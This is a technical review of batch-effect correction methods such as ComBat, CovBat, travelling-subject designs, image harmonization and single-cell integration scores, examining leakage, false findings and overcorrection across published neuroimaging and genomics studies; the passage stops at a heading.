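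Kislik, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improved injury detection through harmonizing multi-site neuroimaging data after experimental TBI*, applied ComBat to scans of 184 rats, most of them with brain injuries, from four laboratories. ComBat failed to remove the site effects when more than 5% of the values were outliers and the data were skewed, and it added variation at the sites without outliers. Skewness is a problem even without outliers, because ComBat shifts and rescales a site's values, which doesn't change the shape of their distribution. They then dropped one outlying site and harmonized the rest using the pooled uninjured animals, which made the differences between injured and uninjured animals larger and easier to detect. But in a study of injury, some extreme values reflect the injury itself, so researchers have to decide which outliers are errors before correcting the data.

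### Correlations between regions

ComBat does not correct correlations between brain regions or between genes. For example, the standardised thicknesses of two regions might each be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 at both sites, but have a correlation of 0.8 at site A and 0 at site B. Neither region alone contains information about the site, so ComBat has nothing to correct.

The pair does reveal the site, because the two values tend to be closer together at site A. Their difference has a variance of 0.4 there, against 2 at site B. Guessing "site A" whenever the values lie within 0.9 of each other, and "site B" otherwise, is right for about 85% of the scans from A and 52% of those from B, or 68% overall if the sites are equally common. A linear probe would not detect the site, because the averages are the same at both sites and the pair is therefore linearly guarded.

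Such differences occur in real data. Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, studied the thickness of 62 cortical regions in 505 people from 64 sites of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. The correlation patterns at the three largest sites looked strikingly different from one another, and ComBat changed them little. But each of these sites had only 20 to 23 people, too few to estimate 1,891 correlations well, so some of the difference must have been due to chance.

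Chen and colleagues proposed CovBat (Correcting Covariance Batch Effects), which works in four steps:

1. Run ComBat, then subtract the estimated effects of covariates such as age, leaving residuals.
2. Pool the residuals from all sites and find their principal components. Each person now has a score on every component.
3. For the components that explain most of the variance (95% in the main analysis), shift and rescale the scores so that every site has the same mean and variance.
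4. Turn the scores back into thickness values and add the covariate effects back.

In the two-region example, the principal components are the sum and the difference of the regions, each divided by √2. When the two sites have equal numbers of people, CovBat changes these components as follows.

| | Site A before | Site B before | Both sites after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the sum component | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
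| Variance of the difference component | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Correlation between the regions | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each region still has a variance of 1, and the pair no longer reveals the site. The correction is complete here because the same two components describe both sites. If the sites varied along different directions, rescaling the scores on shared components would bring the sites' correlations closer together but not make them equal.

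To test the method, Chen and colleagues split the 505 people at random into halves 100 times, trained a random forest on one half and tested it on the other. They asked it whether a scan came from a Siemens scanner and, separately, whether the person had Alzheimer's disease and what sex they were. The median AUROCs were:

| | Siemens scanner | Alzheimer's disease | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
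| After ComBat | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| After CovBat | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

CovBat hid the manufacturer from this classifier without making disease or sex harder to predict. But both corrections used diagnosis as a covariate, which can itself help preserve or even create a difference between patients and healthy people. The test also covered only one yes-or-no question about the manufacturer, and the answer to that is easier to hide than which of 64 sites a scan came from.

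CovBat did less well in the same paper's simulations, where it reduced severe differences in covariance but did not eliminate them. With 25 people per site and 48 or more brain measures, it could even make a site easier to detect, because it rescaled components whose variance it had estimated poorly. Correcting more components helped up to a point, but beyond that it led to overfitting and made the correction worse, unless the sites were large.

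### Keeping test data out of the fit

An AUROC of 0.46 is slightly worse than guessing, but a classifier that found no site differences should do about as well as guessing. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues fitted the corrections to all 505 people before splitting them into halves. Suppose a correction makes the values of four people from one site average 0. If the two in the training half average +1, the two in the test half must average −1. The classifier learns that people from this site have high values, so it is systematically wrong about the test half.

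This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data enters the training process. Leakage usually inflates a classifier's measured performance, but here it lowers it, which makes the correction look more effective than it is. An appendix to the CovBat paper reports largely similar results when the correction is fitted to only part of the data, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole improvement over ComBat.

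Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, measured the effect of leakage. They simulated three sites with 25 people each, where guessing identifies the site 33% of the time. When they fitted ComBat on data that included the test set, a classifier identified the site only 25% of the time. When they fitted it on the training data alone, accuracy was 34%, close to the 33% on a separate test set. Leakage distorted accuracy less with larger sites, but with 250 people per site, accuracy with leakage was still only 29%.

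They then used real scans of 1,740 healthy people aged 5 to 87 from 36 sites. For each person, they measured the thickness of the cortex and its fractal dimension, a number that describes how intricately it folds. They harmonized the two kinds of measure separately, because a scanner may not affect both in the same way, and had ComBat fit a curve for age instead of a straight line. The next table gives the results for thickness as balanced accuracy, the share of scans assigned to the correct site, averaged over sites.

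| Group | Sites | Guessing | Uncorrected | ComBat fitted to everyone | ComBat fitted to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 11 | 9% | 45% | 9% | 13% |
| Adolescents | 9 | 11% | 45% | 13% | 15% |
| Adults | 12 | 8% | 40% | 9% | 9% |
| All ages | 36 | 3% | 28% | 6% | 7% |

ComBat removed most of the site information, but the reliable figures, in the last column, are mostly still above the guessing rate. Among adolescents, the site could still be identified from fractal dimension 22% of the time.

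ComBat deliberately preserves the effects of age, so a classifier could beat the guessing rate even after the site effect is gone. If one site scanned children and another scanned pensioners, for example, it could tell the sites apart by age alone. Marzi and colleagues therefore shuffled the site labels 5,000 times, only among people in the same five-year age band, and recorded a classifier's accuracy each time. They call the site effect removed if the accuracy on the real labels is statistically indistinguishable from the accuracies on the shuffled labels, and reduced if it is higher than those but lower than before the correction.

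There were eight comparisons, covering two kinds of measure in each of four groups. With ComBat fitted to everyone, the site effect counted as removed in four of them according to the paper's text and in five according to its table. With ComBat fitted to the training data alone, it counted as removed only for thickness measures in adults and was reduced in the other seven comparisons. "Removed" overstates the result, because it means only that one type of classifier, with samples of this size, found no significant trace of the site.

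Leakage also made age predictions look slightly more accurate. Across all ages, the typical error in predicting age from thickness was 7.35 years with ComBat fitted to everyone and 7.55 years with ComBat fitted only to the training data.

### New people and new scanners

When a hospital uses a harmonized model, its next patient, like the test half of a study, was not in the data used to fit the correction. If the patient's scanner was in that data, the hospital can apply ComBat's saved estimates to the new scan. Fitzgerald and Talavage (2025), in *Evaluating Transferability of ComBat Harmonization of Diffusion Tensor Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data*, tried this with 314 adolescents from two sites. They repeatedly fitted ComBat to a random group and applied the saved correction to others from the same scanners.

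The saved correction made the sites more alike, but less so than refitting ComBat to everyone. Some of that gap is presumably the leakage that Marzi and colleagues describe, since refitting adjusts the same people who are then used to measure success. The combined data remained acceptably harmonized with up to about 25% new people for fractional anisotropy, but only about 10% for mean diffusivity, which measures how freely water moves overall. These limits come from a single pair of scanners and may not hold elsewhere. *Assessment of ComBat Harmonization Performance on Structural Magnetic Resonance Imaging Measurements* (Tassi, Bianchi and Maggioni, 2024) reports that a correction also worked on unseen grey-matter volumes from the same three sites, although ComBat's success varied between measures and brain regions.

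A new scanner has no saved estimates to apply, so somebody must first scan enough people on it to estimate its additive and multiplicative effects. Jodoin and colleagues then fit the new site separately to a fixed reference of roughly 700 Cam-CAN participants aged 18 to 87. Like Stein and colleagues' reference batch, this leaves the data already in the study unchanged. But the approach still relies on ComBat's other assumptions. If a new clinic scans only people in their eighties, the comparison depends on the few reference participants of that age, and the method still assumes that age has the same effect on both scanners.

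### Scanning the same people at every site

The corrections described so far estimate a scanner's effect by comparing different people, so they depend on having recorded how those people differ. A travelling subject, who visits several scanners within a short time, avoids this problem because the differences between that person's scans come mostly from the scanners. Two scans of the same person on different scanners stand in for the counterfactual pair X(s) and X(s′).

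The pair isn't a perfect substitute, because two scans of one person differ even on the same machine. To allow for this, Warrington, Ntata and colleagues (2023), in *A resource for development and comparison of multimodal brain 3 T MRI*, scanned ten people on six scanners at five sites and scanned four of them five more times on a single machine, making 80 sessions in total. The repeats show how much variation to expect when the scanner stays the same. A good correction should reduce the variation between scanners to about that level. Going further would remove ordinary noise or real differences between people.

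Shou, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization*, used travelling subjects to fit a correction. Fourteen healthy adults visited four scanners within three months. In 40 of 82 brain regions, the measured volume differed significantly between scanners in these same people. The researchers modelled each volume as

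x = (effect of the scanner) + (effect of the person) + noise

Because everyone was due to visit every scanner, differences in recruitment could not affect the estimates. The researchers then subtracted the scanner effects from the scans of 294 children, 116 of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). For comparison, they also corrected the children's scans with ComBat. They estimated the remaining measurement bias and sampling bias as average effect sizes.

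| | Measurement bias | Sampling bias, children without ADHD | Sampling bias, children with ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Travelling-subject correction | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| ComBat | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.026 |

ComBat removed more of the measurement bias than the travelling-subject correction did, but it also removed about a third of the sampling bias, meaning the real differences between the groups of children at each site. Shou and colleagues conclude that the travelling-subject correction, which left the sampling bias nearly intact, is the more accurate method.

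The evidence for that is mixed. The travelling-subject correction removed only about 14% of the measurement bias, perhaps because 14 travelling subjects are too few for precise estimates, or because scanners distort images of adult and child brains differently. The split between measurement bias and sampling bias is also uncertain. Osaka and Chiba each had a single scanner, so in the children's data from those sites, the regression largely can't separate the effect of the scanner from differences in who was recruited. Some of the estimated sampling bias may therefore come from the scanner. In the travelling subjects' data, both corrections raised the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from differences between people, from 0.60 to 0.68.

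### Correcting the image itself

ComBat and CovBat adjust measurements that software has already extracted from the scans. Other methods intervene earlier. Yang and colleagues describe open-source scanning sequences that run the same way on different manufacturers' machines. In one comparison of two scanners, such a sequence reduced the between-scanner variation in fractional anisotropy by 35% to 50%. A new sequence cannot correct existing scans, so other methods redraw those images as if they came from a different scanner.

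HACA3 is a neural network of this kind. It separates a scan into anatomy, contrast and image quality, then combines the anatomy with the contrast of a target scan. In *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a new version, HACA3+, on scans of 996 people from 132 scanners and tested it on travelling subjects. One healthy man had visited 116 scanners. Harmonization reduced the standard deviation of his measured cerebral white matter volume from 6.2% of the mean to 1.5%. For the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, it fell from 4.1% to 2.6%. Variation fell in all nine regions, and average variation also fell in five people scanned at three institutions.

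Agreement between scans of one man cannot show that the method preserves what makes his brain different from other people's, because a network that produced the same average brain for everyone would also give perfect agreement. The test also used the man's first scan as both the target and the reference for judging the others, so any error in that scan would count as correct.

Yang and colleagues warn that image-level methods can alter anatomy or add artefacts, especially when they use complex generative models. *Machine Learning for Brain MRI Data Harmonisation*, a systematic review, adds that methods trained without matched pairs of scans may lose information about the individual. Such training often rewards a network for producing images that look as if they came from the target site. The network can then make an image look more typical of that site by erasing a patient's lesion if the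 site scanned mostly healthy people, or by adding a false lesion if it scanned mostly patients.

HACA3+ is partly protected against this because it keeps a separate representation of anatomy and does not fill in regions that are missing from every scan it receives. However, Hays and colleagues tested it mainly on healthy people and people with multiple sclerosis, so its effect on tumours or strokes is unknown. Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods can achieve site invariance, but researchers still need to verify whether these methods preserve biological information. Their conclusion about site invariance seems too optimistic, given that Marzi and colleagues could still detect the site in seven of their eight comparisons.

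## How can correction create false findings or erase real ones?

ComBat can remove disease signal along with the batch effect. Including diagnosis as a covariate prevents this, but the corrected data can make the difference between sick and healthy people look more certain than it is. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, trace both problems to groups that are unevenly spread across the batches.

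### What an uneven design costs

Suppose a study compares 60 patients (group A) with 60 healthy people (group B) in two batches:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Batch 2 | 50 | 10 |

For a single gene, let each value be the sum of a baseline, a group effect, a batch effect and noise with variance σ². This is ComBat's model without the shrinkage and the multiplicative term.

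Comparing A with B inside one batch cancels the batch effect. The difference between the two averages then has variance σ²(1/n_A + 1/n_B), which Nygaard and colleagues write as σ²/ν, where

ν = 1 / (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

is an effective sample size. In batch 1 it is 1/(1/10 + 1/50) ≈ 8.3, and in batch 2 it is the same. The best overall estimate averages the two within-batch differences, and its effective size is the sum, 16.7. Its variance is therefore σ²/16.7 = 0.060σ².

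A regression that includes both group and batch gives this estimate and this variance. If a researcher instead subtracts the estimated batch effects first and then compares the groups without including batch, the estimated difference is the same, but the variance is calculated as if the data were a simple comparison of 60 people with 60 others. The nominal effective size is then 1/(1/60 + 1/60) = 30, so the variance appears to be only 0.033σ².

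The missing variance comes from errors in the estimated batch effects. If the correction lowers every value in batch 1 by d too much, group A's average falls by d/6, because a sixth of its members are in batch 1, and group B's average falls by 5d/6. The difference between the groups therefore changes by 2d/3. In this design d also has variance 0.060σ², so it adds (2/3)² × 0.060σ² = 0.027σ² to the variance of the group difference. The correct total is 0.033σ² + 0.027σ² = 0.060σ², but the later test omits the 0.027σ².

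The test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, so it comes out too large by a factor of √(30/16.7) ≈ 1.34. A 5% test normally requires a statistic beyond 1.96. Here a correctly calculated statistic only has to be beyond 1.96/1.34 = 1.46, which happens by chance about 14% of the time. Stricter thresholds make the relative error worse. A nominal 0.1% test gives a false positive about 1.4% of the time, 14 times too often. Researchers who test thousands of genes depend on such strict thresholds.

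A larger study doesn't lower the error rate. With ten times as many people in every cell of the table, the effective size would be 167 and the nominal size 300, so the test would still err 14% of the time. The two sizes are equal only if every batch contains the groups in the same proportions.

Leaving diagnosis out of the correction causes the opposite error. Suppose the true difference between the groups is Δ. Centring the batches subtracts each batch's average, which includes part of this difference. It removes 5Δ/6 from batch 2, which contains most of group A, and Δ/6 from batch 1, which contains most of group B. This leaves a difference of 0.56Δ between the groups, so the overcorrection erases 44% of a real effect.

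Nygaard and colleagues recommend spreading the groups evenly over the batches, or otherwise including batch in the final analysis. They also warn against relying on a diagnostic to show that corrected data are free of batch effects. Such a check can easily miss the error described here, because the correction has already aligned the batches in the same data that the check examines.

### Testing the correction on random numbers

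To check the argument, Nygaard and colleagues took a worked example from the documentation of sva, a software package that includes ComBat, and replaced the real data with random numbers. The groups did not differ, so 5% of the p-values should have been below 0.05, but there were too many small p-values after they ran ComBat with the groups preserved. They then simulated 12, 120 and 1,200 samples, with the two groups split 1:5 in one batch and 5:1 in the other, and added batch effects to a tenth of 20,000 genes. The excess of small p-values did not shrink as the sample grew. When there were no batch effects, ComBat's shrinkage reduced the problem somewhat by pulling the estimated batch effects towards zero.

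Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), including Evan Johnson, who had helped to develop ComBat, measured the error in more detail in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction*. They attribute it to subtracting the same estimated batch effect from every value in a batch, which makes those values correlated, although the later test assumes that they are independent. Their fix, ComBat+Cor, calculates this correlation from the study design and accounts for it in the test.

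Their simulation copied the design of a bladder cancer study with 57 samples in five batches, three of which contained only cancer samples or only controls. The table shows the share of unaffected genes that a test at the 5% level wrongly flagged.

| | No batch effects | Averages differ a lot | Averages and noise differ slightly | Averages and noise differ a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.9% | 37.8% | 33.3% | 31.2% |
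| Batch included in the regression | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| ComBat, then ignoring batch | 5.6% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 3.5% |
| ComBat+Cor | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 0.6% |

For this design the effective size is 6.3 and the nominal size is 11.9, so Nygaard's formula gives an error rate of about 16%, close to the 15.5% that ComBat produced when only the averages differed. ComBat was still much better than no correction. But in the third column, 1,286 of the 3,264 genes found with ComBat (39%) were false, even though the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings, was set at 5%. The share with ComBat+Cor was 3.7%.

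The last column complicates the advice to include batch in the regression. An ordinary regression assumes equal noise in every batch. When the noise differed greatly between batches, it made too many errors and found only 90% of the real differences. ComBat, which rescales the noise, found 98% and kept its error rate below the nominal 5%. The safer approach therefore depends on how much the noise differs between batches as well as on the balance of the groups.

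Even a balanced design can give false findings if there are many small batches. In *Simulating ComBat*, Zindler, Frieling and colleagues (2020) generated random values for 48 samples at 758,289 sites of DNA methylation, a chemical mark on DNA. They then used ComBat to correct for six chips and for eight positions on each chip. At a false discovery rate of 5%, an average of 3,160 sites were falsely significant when the groups were balanced over the chips, and 109,097 when they were unbalanced. This happens partly because each estimated batch average includes some noise, so removing it makes the corrected values vary less than they should. The later test doesn't allow for this.

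In simulations with 768 samples on 96 chips, the balanced design gave no false findings, while the unbalanced one gave more than 500,000. Leaving the group variable out of the ComBat model avoided nearly all the false findings in unbalanced data but made real differences much harder to detect.

Zindler and colleagues also ran ComBat on random numbers with the same layouts as two published studies in which thousands of sites had become significant after ComBat. The first study had reported 9,612 significant sites in one comparison and 19,214 in another, and the random numbers produced about 11,300 and 23,500. The second had reported 94,191, and the random numbers produced about 103,000. Researchers can run this test once their design is fixed, before they look at real results.

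### A disputed drug comparison

Nygaard and colleagues also reanalysed a published comparison of Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis, with a generic version called Glatimer. The original researchers had treated cells with Copaxone (34 samples), Glatimer (11 samples) or one of 14 other treatments, and measured gene expression on 17 chips. Several chips had samples from only one of the two drugs, so they added to the nominal sample size without allowing a direct comparison of the drugs.

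Using ComBat to correct for chip while preserving treatment, and then leaving chip out of the regression, gave 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs at a false discovery rate of 5%. Including chip in the regression instead of correcting with ComBat gave 11 such genes.

In another dataset, from the paper that introduced ComBat, the same change reduced findings from 1,003 to 377. Uneven groups can explain little of that drop, because the effective size was 6.8, close to the nominal size of 7.2. ComBat's rescaling of the noise, which the formula ignores, may have contributed.

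The researchers behind the drug study replied. Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind (2016), in *Letter to the Editor response*, accept that correcting first can overstate significance in some cases, but they dispute the figure of 11. Each array on these chips has two strips that measure the same sample, and they argue that averaging the strips discards information. Their table compares several analyses, again at a false discovery rate of 5%:

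| Treatment of the two strips | Treatment of the chip | Genes that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | Included in the regression (figure from Nygaard and colleagues) | 11 |
| Averaged | ComBat, preserving treatment | 974 |
| Separate, allowing for their correlation | Included in the regression | 1,474 |
| Separate, with a mixed-effects model | Included in the model | 1,968 |

Part of the jump from 11 to 1,474 could come from preprocessing rather than from how these analyses treated the strips. Nygaard and colleagues report using a version of the data that was preprocessed differently from the one in the original analysis, whereas Towfic and colleagues describe the reanalysis as if it had used the original version.

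The argument about replicates is also weaker than it looks. Measuring the same cells twice reduces measurement error, but averaging the two measurements already achieves that, and the second measurement adds no information about how much samples differ from one another. If every sample has two strips, a model that correctly treats each pair as coming from one sample should usually give nearly the same test result as the averages. An increase of more than a thousand genes suggests that something else changed, or that the models treated the strips as more independent than they were.

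Li and colleagues followed Nygaard's processing and identified 1,928 genes as differing between Glatimer and Copaxone when they used ComBat, but none when they used ComBat+Cor. They acknowledge that mixed-effects models have found differences in this dataset. ComBat+Cor can be too cautious, and with only 11 Glatimer samples, many on chips without Copaxone, even a careful analysis could miss real differences. Neither result is therefore good evidence of whether the drugs differ.

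### Correcting for batches that do not exist

Random numbers lack the structure of real cells, so Antonsson and Melsted took real datasets and randomly assigned each cell to one of two equal-sized false batches. They then applied a correction and compared the result with the uncorrected data. A well-calibrated method should change almost nothing, because the two batches differ only by chance. They repeated the test 25 times on each of several datasets, including human blood, human intestine and mouse brain.

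They tested ComBat, MNN, Harmony, scVI and BBKNN, together with ComBat-seq, a version of ComBat for raw counts, and two popular programs, Seurat and LIGER. They measured changes in the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two clusterings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. On one blood dataset, the index was 0.93 for ComBat, 0.92 for Harmony and 0.82 for Seurat. On mouse brain, it was 0.78 for both ComBat and Harmony and 0.71 for Seurat. The other five methods scored considerably lower on both.

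For comparison, Antonsson and Melsted discarded half the sequencing reads in one false batch and applied no correction. On the two datasets where they tried this, only ComBat and Harmony consistently changed the clusters less than discarding the reads did. scVI and LIGER created clusters that came mostly from one false batch, introducing a batch effect where none had existed.

The corrections also changed which genes appeared to differ between cell types. In the uncorrected blood data, 179 of 2,000 genes differed between B cells and a type of T cell. After correction with MNN or Seurat, more than 800 did. In the intestinal data, ComBat raised the number of significant genes from about 200 to about 1,900 when the test included batch as a covariate, even though it had preserved the clusters well. MNN and Seurat caused similar increases.

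Correction also caused false negatives. In the mouse brain data, roughly 800 genes were significant without correction, but about 200 fewer were significant after BBKNN or LIGER. Neither method changes the gene counts, so the loss came from changes in the clusters.

Most of the false gene findings disappeared when Antonsson and Melsted used the corrected data only to form clusters and ran the gene tests on the original counts. They advise researchers to work this way and to include batch in the gene test, which is close to Nygaard's advice. The only method they recommend is Harmony, which did well on both clusters and genes, though it had an advantage on genes because it does not change the counts.

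A method that did nothing would pass this test perfectly, so the test can't show whether a method removes real batch effects. Antonsson and Melsted note that ComBat, one of the best methods here, did worse than newer methods in other studies that measured removal. They also created an artificial batch effect by halving the counts of 100 genes in one cell type in one batch, and saw the same pattern in the results. Real batch effects can involve many more genes and cell types.

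Random splitting also gives both batches the same mixture of cells, so it can't show what happens when a cell type is missing from one batch, which is where MNN and Harmony may merge different types. And the comparison treats the uncorrected data as the truth. scVI replaces noisy counts with model estimates, so some of its changes could be improvements.

Trying to make real batches agree completely can cause overcorrection. Bioconductor's *Using the corrected values* gives the example of the gene *INS-IGF2*, whose level in the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas differs between two datasets. A correction that merges these cells completely must remove that difference, even if it came from the donors, for example by setting the gene to zero everywhere.

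### Treating batch as a cause

Bridgeford and colleagues define a batch effect as a causal effect to separate technical differences from differences between people. The effect is the difference between X(s) and X(s′), the measurements the same person would have in two different batches. An ordinary comparison of batches estimates this effect only if the batches overlap in their recorded covariates and, among people with the same recorded covariates, nothing unrecorded affects both which batch they are in and what their measurement would be.

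Their method tries to enforce overlap before correction:

1. Use covariates such as age and sex to predict each person's batch, and drop people whose covariates make any of the batches very unlikely.
2. Choose a reference batch and match its members with similar people in the other batches.
3. Fit ComBat to the matched people.
4. Apply the correction to unmatched people only if their covariates are similar to those of the matched group.

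By default, the software stops with an error instead of giving an answer if matching leaves fewer than 30 people. The threshold is a convention, and Bridgeford and colleagues advise against treating it as a strict rule.

In the example with 120 people, matching on group keeps ten members of A and ten of B in each batch, 40 people in all. The effective and nominal sizes are now both 10, so the problem that Nygaard and colleagues describe no longer makes the result of a later test on those 40 people look more certain than it is. But a regression on all 120 had an effective size of 16.7, so matching discards useful information, though it relies less on the regression having the right form.

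Bridgeford and colleagues tested this advantage with simulated batches whose measurements differed by 1 on average. When the effect of age was linear, ComBat removed the difference even with poor overlap. When it was curved, ComBat worked only if the age ranges overlapped almost completely. With very little overlap, the batches differed about as much after the correction as before. A version of ComBat that fits curves also failed, because it still had to extrapolate the curve to ages that a batch didn't cover. Correction after matching removed nearly all of the difference. Ordinary ComBat could also create a batch effect when there was none.

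They then examined connectomes, which describe how strongly activity in different brain regions is linked, from more than 1,700 people in 27 brain-imaging datasets. Only age, sex and continent were available for every dataset. Even so, 242 of the 351 possible pairs of datasets had too little overlap to compare. Of the remaining 109 pairs, 66.1% showed a significant difference after matching.

A conventional test that adjusted for the same covariates found a difference in only about a quarter of all pairs of datasets, and almost never when overlap was poor. In one such pair, one dataset contained only women and the other only men, and their ages did not overlap. The conventional result could easily be mistaken for evidence that this pair had no batch effect, when the data could not have revealed one.

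The differences that remained after matching may not be technical. Bridgeford and colleagues concede that three covariates are probably too few, and the datasets may have recruited people who differed in education, health or other ways. Adding covariates would make the comparison fairer but leave even fewer pairs with enough overlap.

The choice of method also affected later conclusions. In five North American datasets with similar participants, the researchers looked for connections that differed between men and women of the same age. Three conventional versions of ComBat gave similar lists of the 100 strongest differences, all closer to the uncorrected results than to the results after matching. Nobody knows the correct list, so this comparison can't show which method is better.

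Matching also limits the questions a study can answer. If two datasets overlap only between the ages of 20 and 25, the matched data can't show how the brain changes over a lifetime. Bridgeford and colleagues suggest analysing such datasets separately and then combining the conclusions.

### When the label is what the model must predict

A hospital using a diagnostic model can't easily accept "no answer" for a patient. It also can't give ComBat the patient's diagnosis, because that is what the model has to predict. *Impact of leakage on data harmonization in machine learning pipelines* (Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem when label proportions differ between sites.

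ComBat's formula can leak the label into the corrected data. ComBat subtracts the label's effect b, divides by the site's multiplicative effect δ\*, and then adds b back undivided, so the corrected value contains an extra b(1 − 1/δ\*). With b = 4 and δ\* = 1.25, entering "sick" instead of "healthy" changes the corrected value of the same scan by 0.8. A classifier with thousands of such features could learn to recognise the label that someone entered.

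When δ\* = 1 the extra term vanishes, so researchers could in principle use the training labels to fit a version of ComBat that corrects only the averages, then apply it to new patients whose labels are unknown. They would still need enough overlap to estimate the averages correctly.

Nieto and colleagues built datasets in which site and label nearly coincided. To predict age, they drew each of four age groups (19–26, 27–40, 41–60 and 61–79) from a different site. For sex, one site was 5% female and the other 95%. For dementia or mild cognitive impairment, one site had 100 patients and 10 healthy people, and the other had the reverse. They also used blood-gas measurements to predict which patients with sepsis would die. Nearly all the deaths were in ten hospitals and nearly all the survivors were in ten others. The table shows average errors for age and AUROCs in the other columns.

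| | Age | Sex | Dementia or impairment | Death from sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmonization | 6.2 years | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| ComBat without labels | 15.9 years | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| ComBat given the test labels | 4.3 years | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.1 years | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

When ComBat was run without labels, it treated age differences between sites as site effects and removed them. The model then predicted roughly the average age for everyone. When ComBat was given the test labels, it kept the age signal, but no hospital could use it that way on a new patient.

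PrettYharmonize is meant to avoid this choice. It trains ComBat and a predictive model with the known labels of the training data. To handle a new patient without the true label, it corrects the measurements once for every possible label and makes a prediction from each version. A second model, trained on sets of such predictions, combines them into a final answer.

On simulated data that contained only site effects, an ordinary classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 75% to 83%. PrettYharmonize reduced this to between 52% and 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nieto and colleagues say the site effect was successfully removed, but the scores at the upper end of that range suggest that some of it remained.

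They also repeated the four prediction tasks on data with labels balanced across sites. ComBat without labels no longer destroyed the signal, but no form of harmonization meaningfully improved on simply pooling the data. The AUROC for dementia or impairment was 0.71 with every method. For deaths from sepsis, PrettYharmonize scored 0.71, slightly below the 0.72 without harmonization, although it had been well ahead when site and outcome nearly coincided.

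That lead may therefore have come from the hospitals rather than from better use of the blood-gas measurements. The training and test patients came from the same hospitals, and the link between hospital and outcome was the same in both sets, so a model could score well by recognising the hospital. Nieto and colleagues say that further work must separate the benefit of harmonization from that of combining several predictions. Testing the trained model on hospitals where the link is absent or reversed would show whether it had learned anything about the patients.

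## How far can the scores that certify batch removal be trusted?

Researchers who combine single-cell datasets usually judge the result by two groups of scores. Batch-removal scores measure how well cells from different batches mix, and conservation scores measure how much biological variation remains. Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known collection, scIB, in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* and used its 14 scores to compare 16 correction methods on 13 tasks, the largest with about a million cells.

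### Scores for mixing

Most of these scores need only an embedding Z and a batch label for each cell, so researchers can also apply them to the features of other networks, such as pathology models.

**kBET** (the k-nearest-neighbour batch effect test) comes from *A test metric for assessing single-cell RNA-seq batch correction*, by Büttner, Miao and colleagues. It counts how many of a cell's k nearest neighbours belong to each batch, and uses a chi-squared test to compare these counts with the batch proportions in the whole dataset. Repeating the test around many randomly chosen cells gives a rejection rate, which is low when the batches are well mixed.

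**LISI** (the local inverse Simpson's index) is the effective number of batches near a cell:

LISI = 1 / Σₛ pₛ²

where pₛ is the share of neighbours from batch s. It is 1 if all the neighbours come from one batch, and B if B batches are equally common. The usual version, given in *Online single-cell data integration through projecting heterogeneous datasets*, gives closer neighbours more weight. Luecken and colleagues rescale the median over all cells to (LISI − 1)/(B − 1), so that 1 should mean perfect mixing.

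Suppose a dataset has two equally large batches. The table shows both calculations for a neighbourhood of ten cells with equal weights.

| Cells from batches 1 and 2 | Chi-squared | kBET at the 5% level | LISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | Not rejected | 2.00 |
| 8 and 2 | 3.6 | Not rejected | 1.47 |
| 9 and 1 | 6.4 | Rejected | 1.22 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | Rejected | 1.00 |

In the second row, the expected count for kBET is five cells from each batch, so chi-squared is (8 − 5)²/5 + (2 − 5)²/5 = 3.6, just below the threshold of 3.84. LISI is 1/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47.

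With 50 neighbours in the same proportions, chi-squared would be 18 and kBET would reject, while LISI would still be 1.47. A kBET rejection rate therefore depends on neighbourhood size as well as mixing. LISI doesn't account for each batch's share of the dataset. If batch 1 made up 80% of the dataset, a neighbourhood with eight cells from batch 1 and two from batch 2 would match the overall proportions exactly and chi-squared would be 0, but the rescaled LISI would be only 0.47.

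**Batch silhouette width** adapts a measure of how well clusters separate. For one cell, let a be its average distance to the other cells in its batch, and b its average distance to the cells in the nearest other batch. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If the two batches overlap, a and b are about equal and s is near 0. Luecken and colleagues average 1 − |s| within each cell type and then across types, so the best score is 1.

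**Principal component regression** estimates the share of variance that batch explains. It multiplies each principal component's share of the total variance by the fraction of that component's variance that batch explains, then adds the products. If two components hold 60% and 40% of the variance, and batch explains half of the first and a tenth of the second, the total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34%. The total is zero whenever every batch has the same mean, so a perfect score shows only that the means are equal.

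All four scores can miss batch information that a simple probe would find. Suppose Z has 50 features with variance 1, independent of each other and of batch, and one more feature that is 0.1 in batch 1 and −0.1 in batch 2. A threshold at 0 on that last feature identifies the batch of every cell. But the feature adds only 0.04 to the squared distance between cells from different batches, while the others add about 100 on average, so the neighbourhoods mix almost perfectly. Batch explains 0.02% of the variance. Good scores therefore show that batch has little influence on the distances between cells, which may be all that clustering requires, but Z may still contain information about S.

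### Scores for biology

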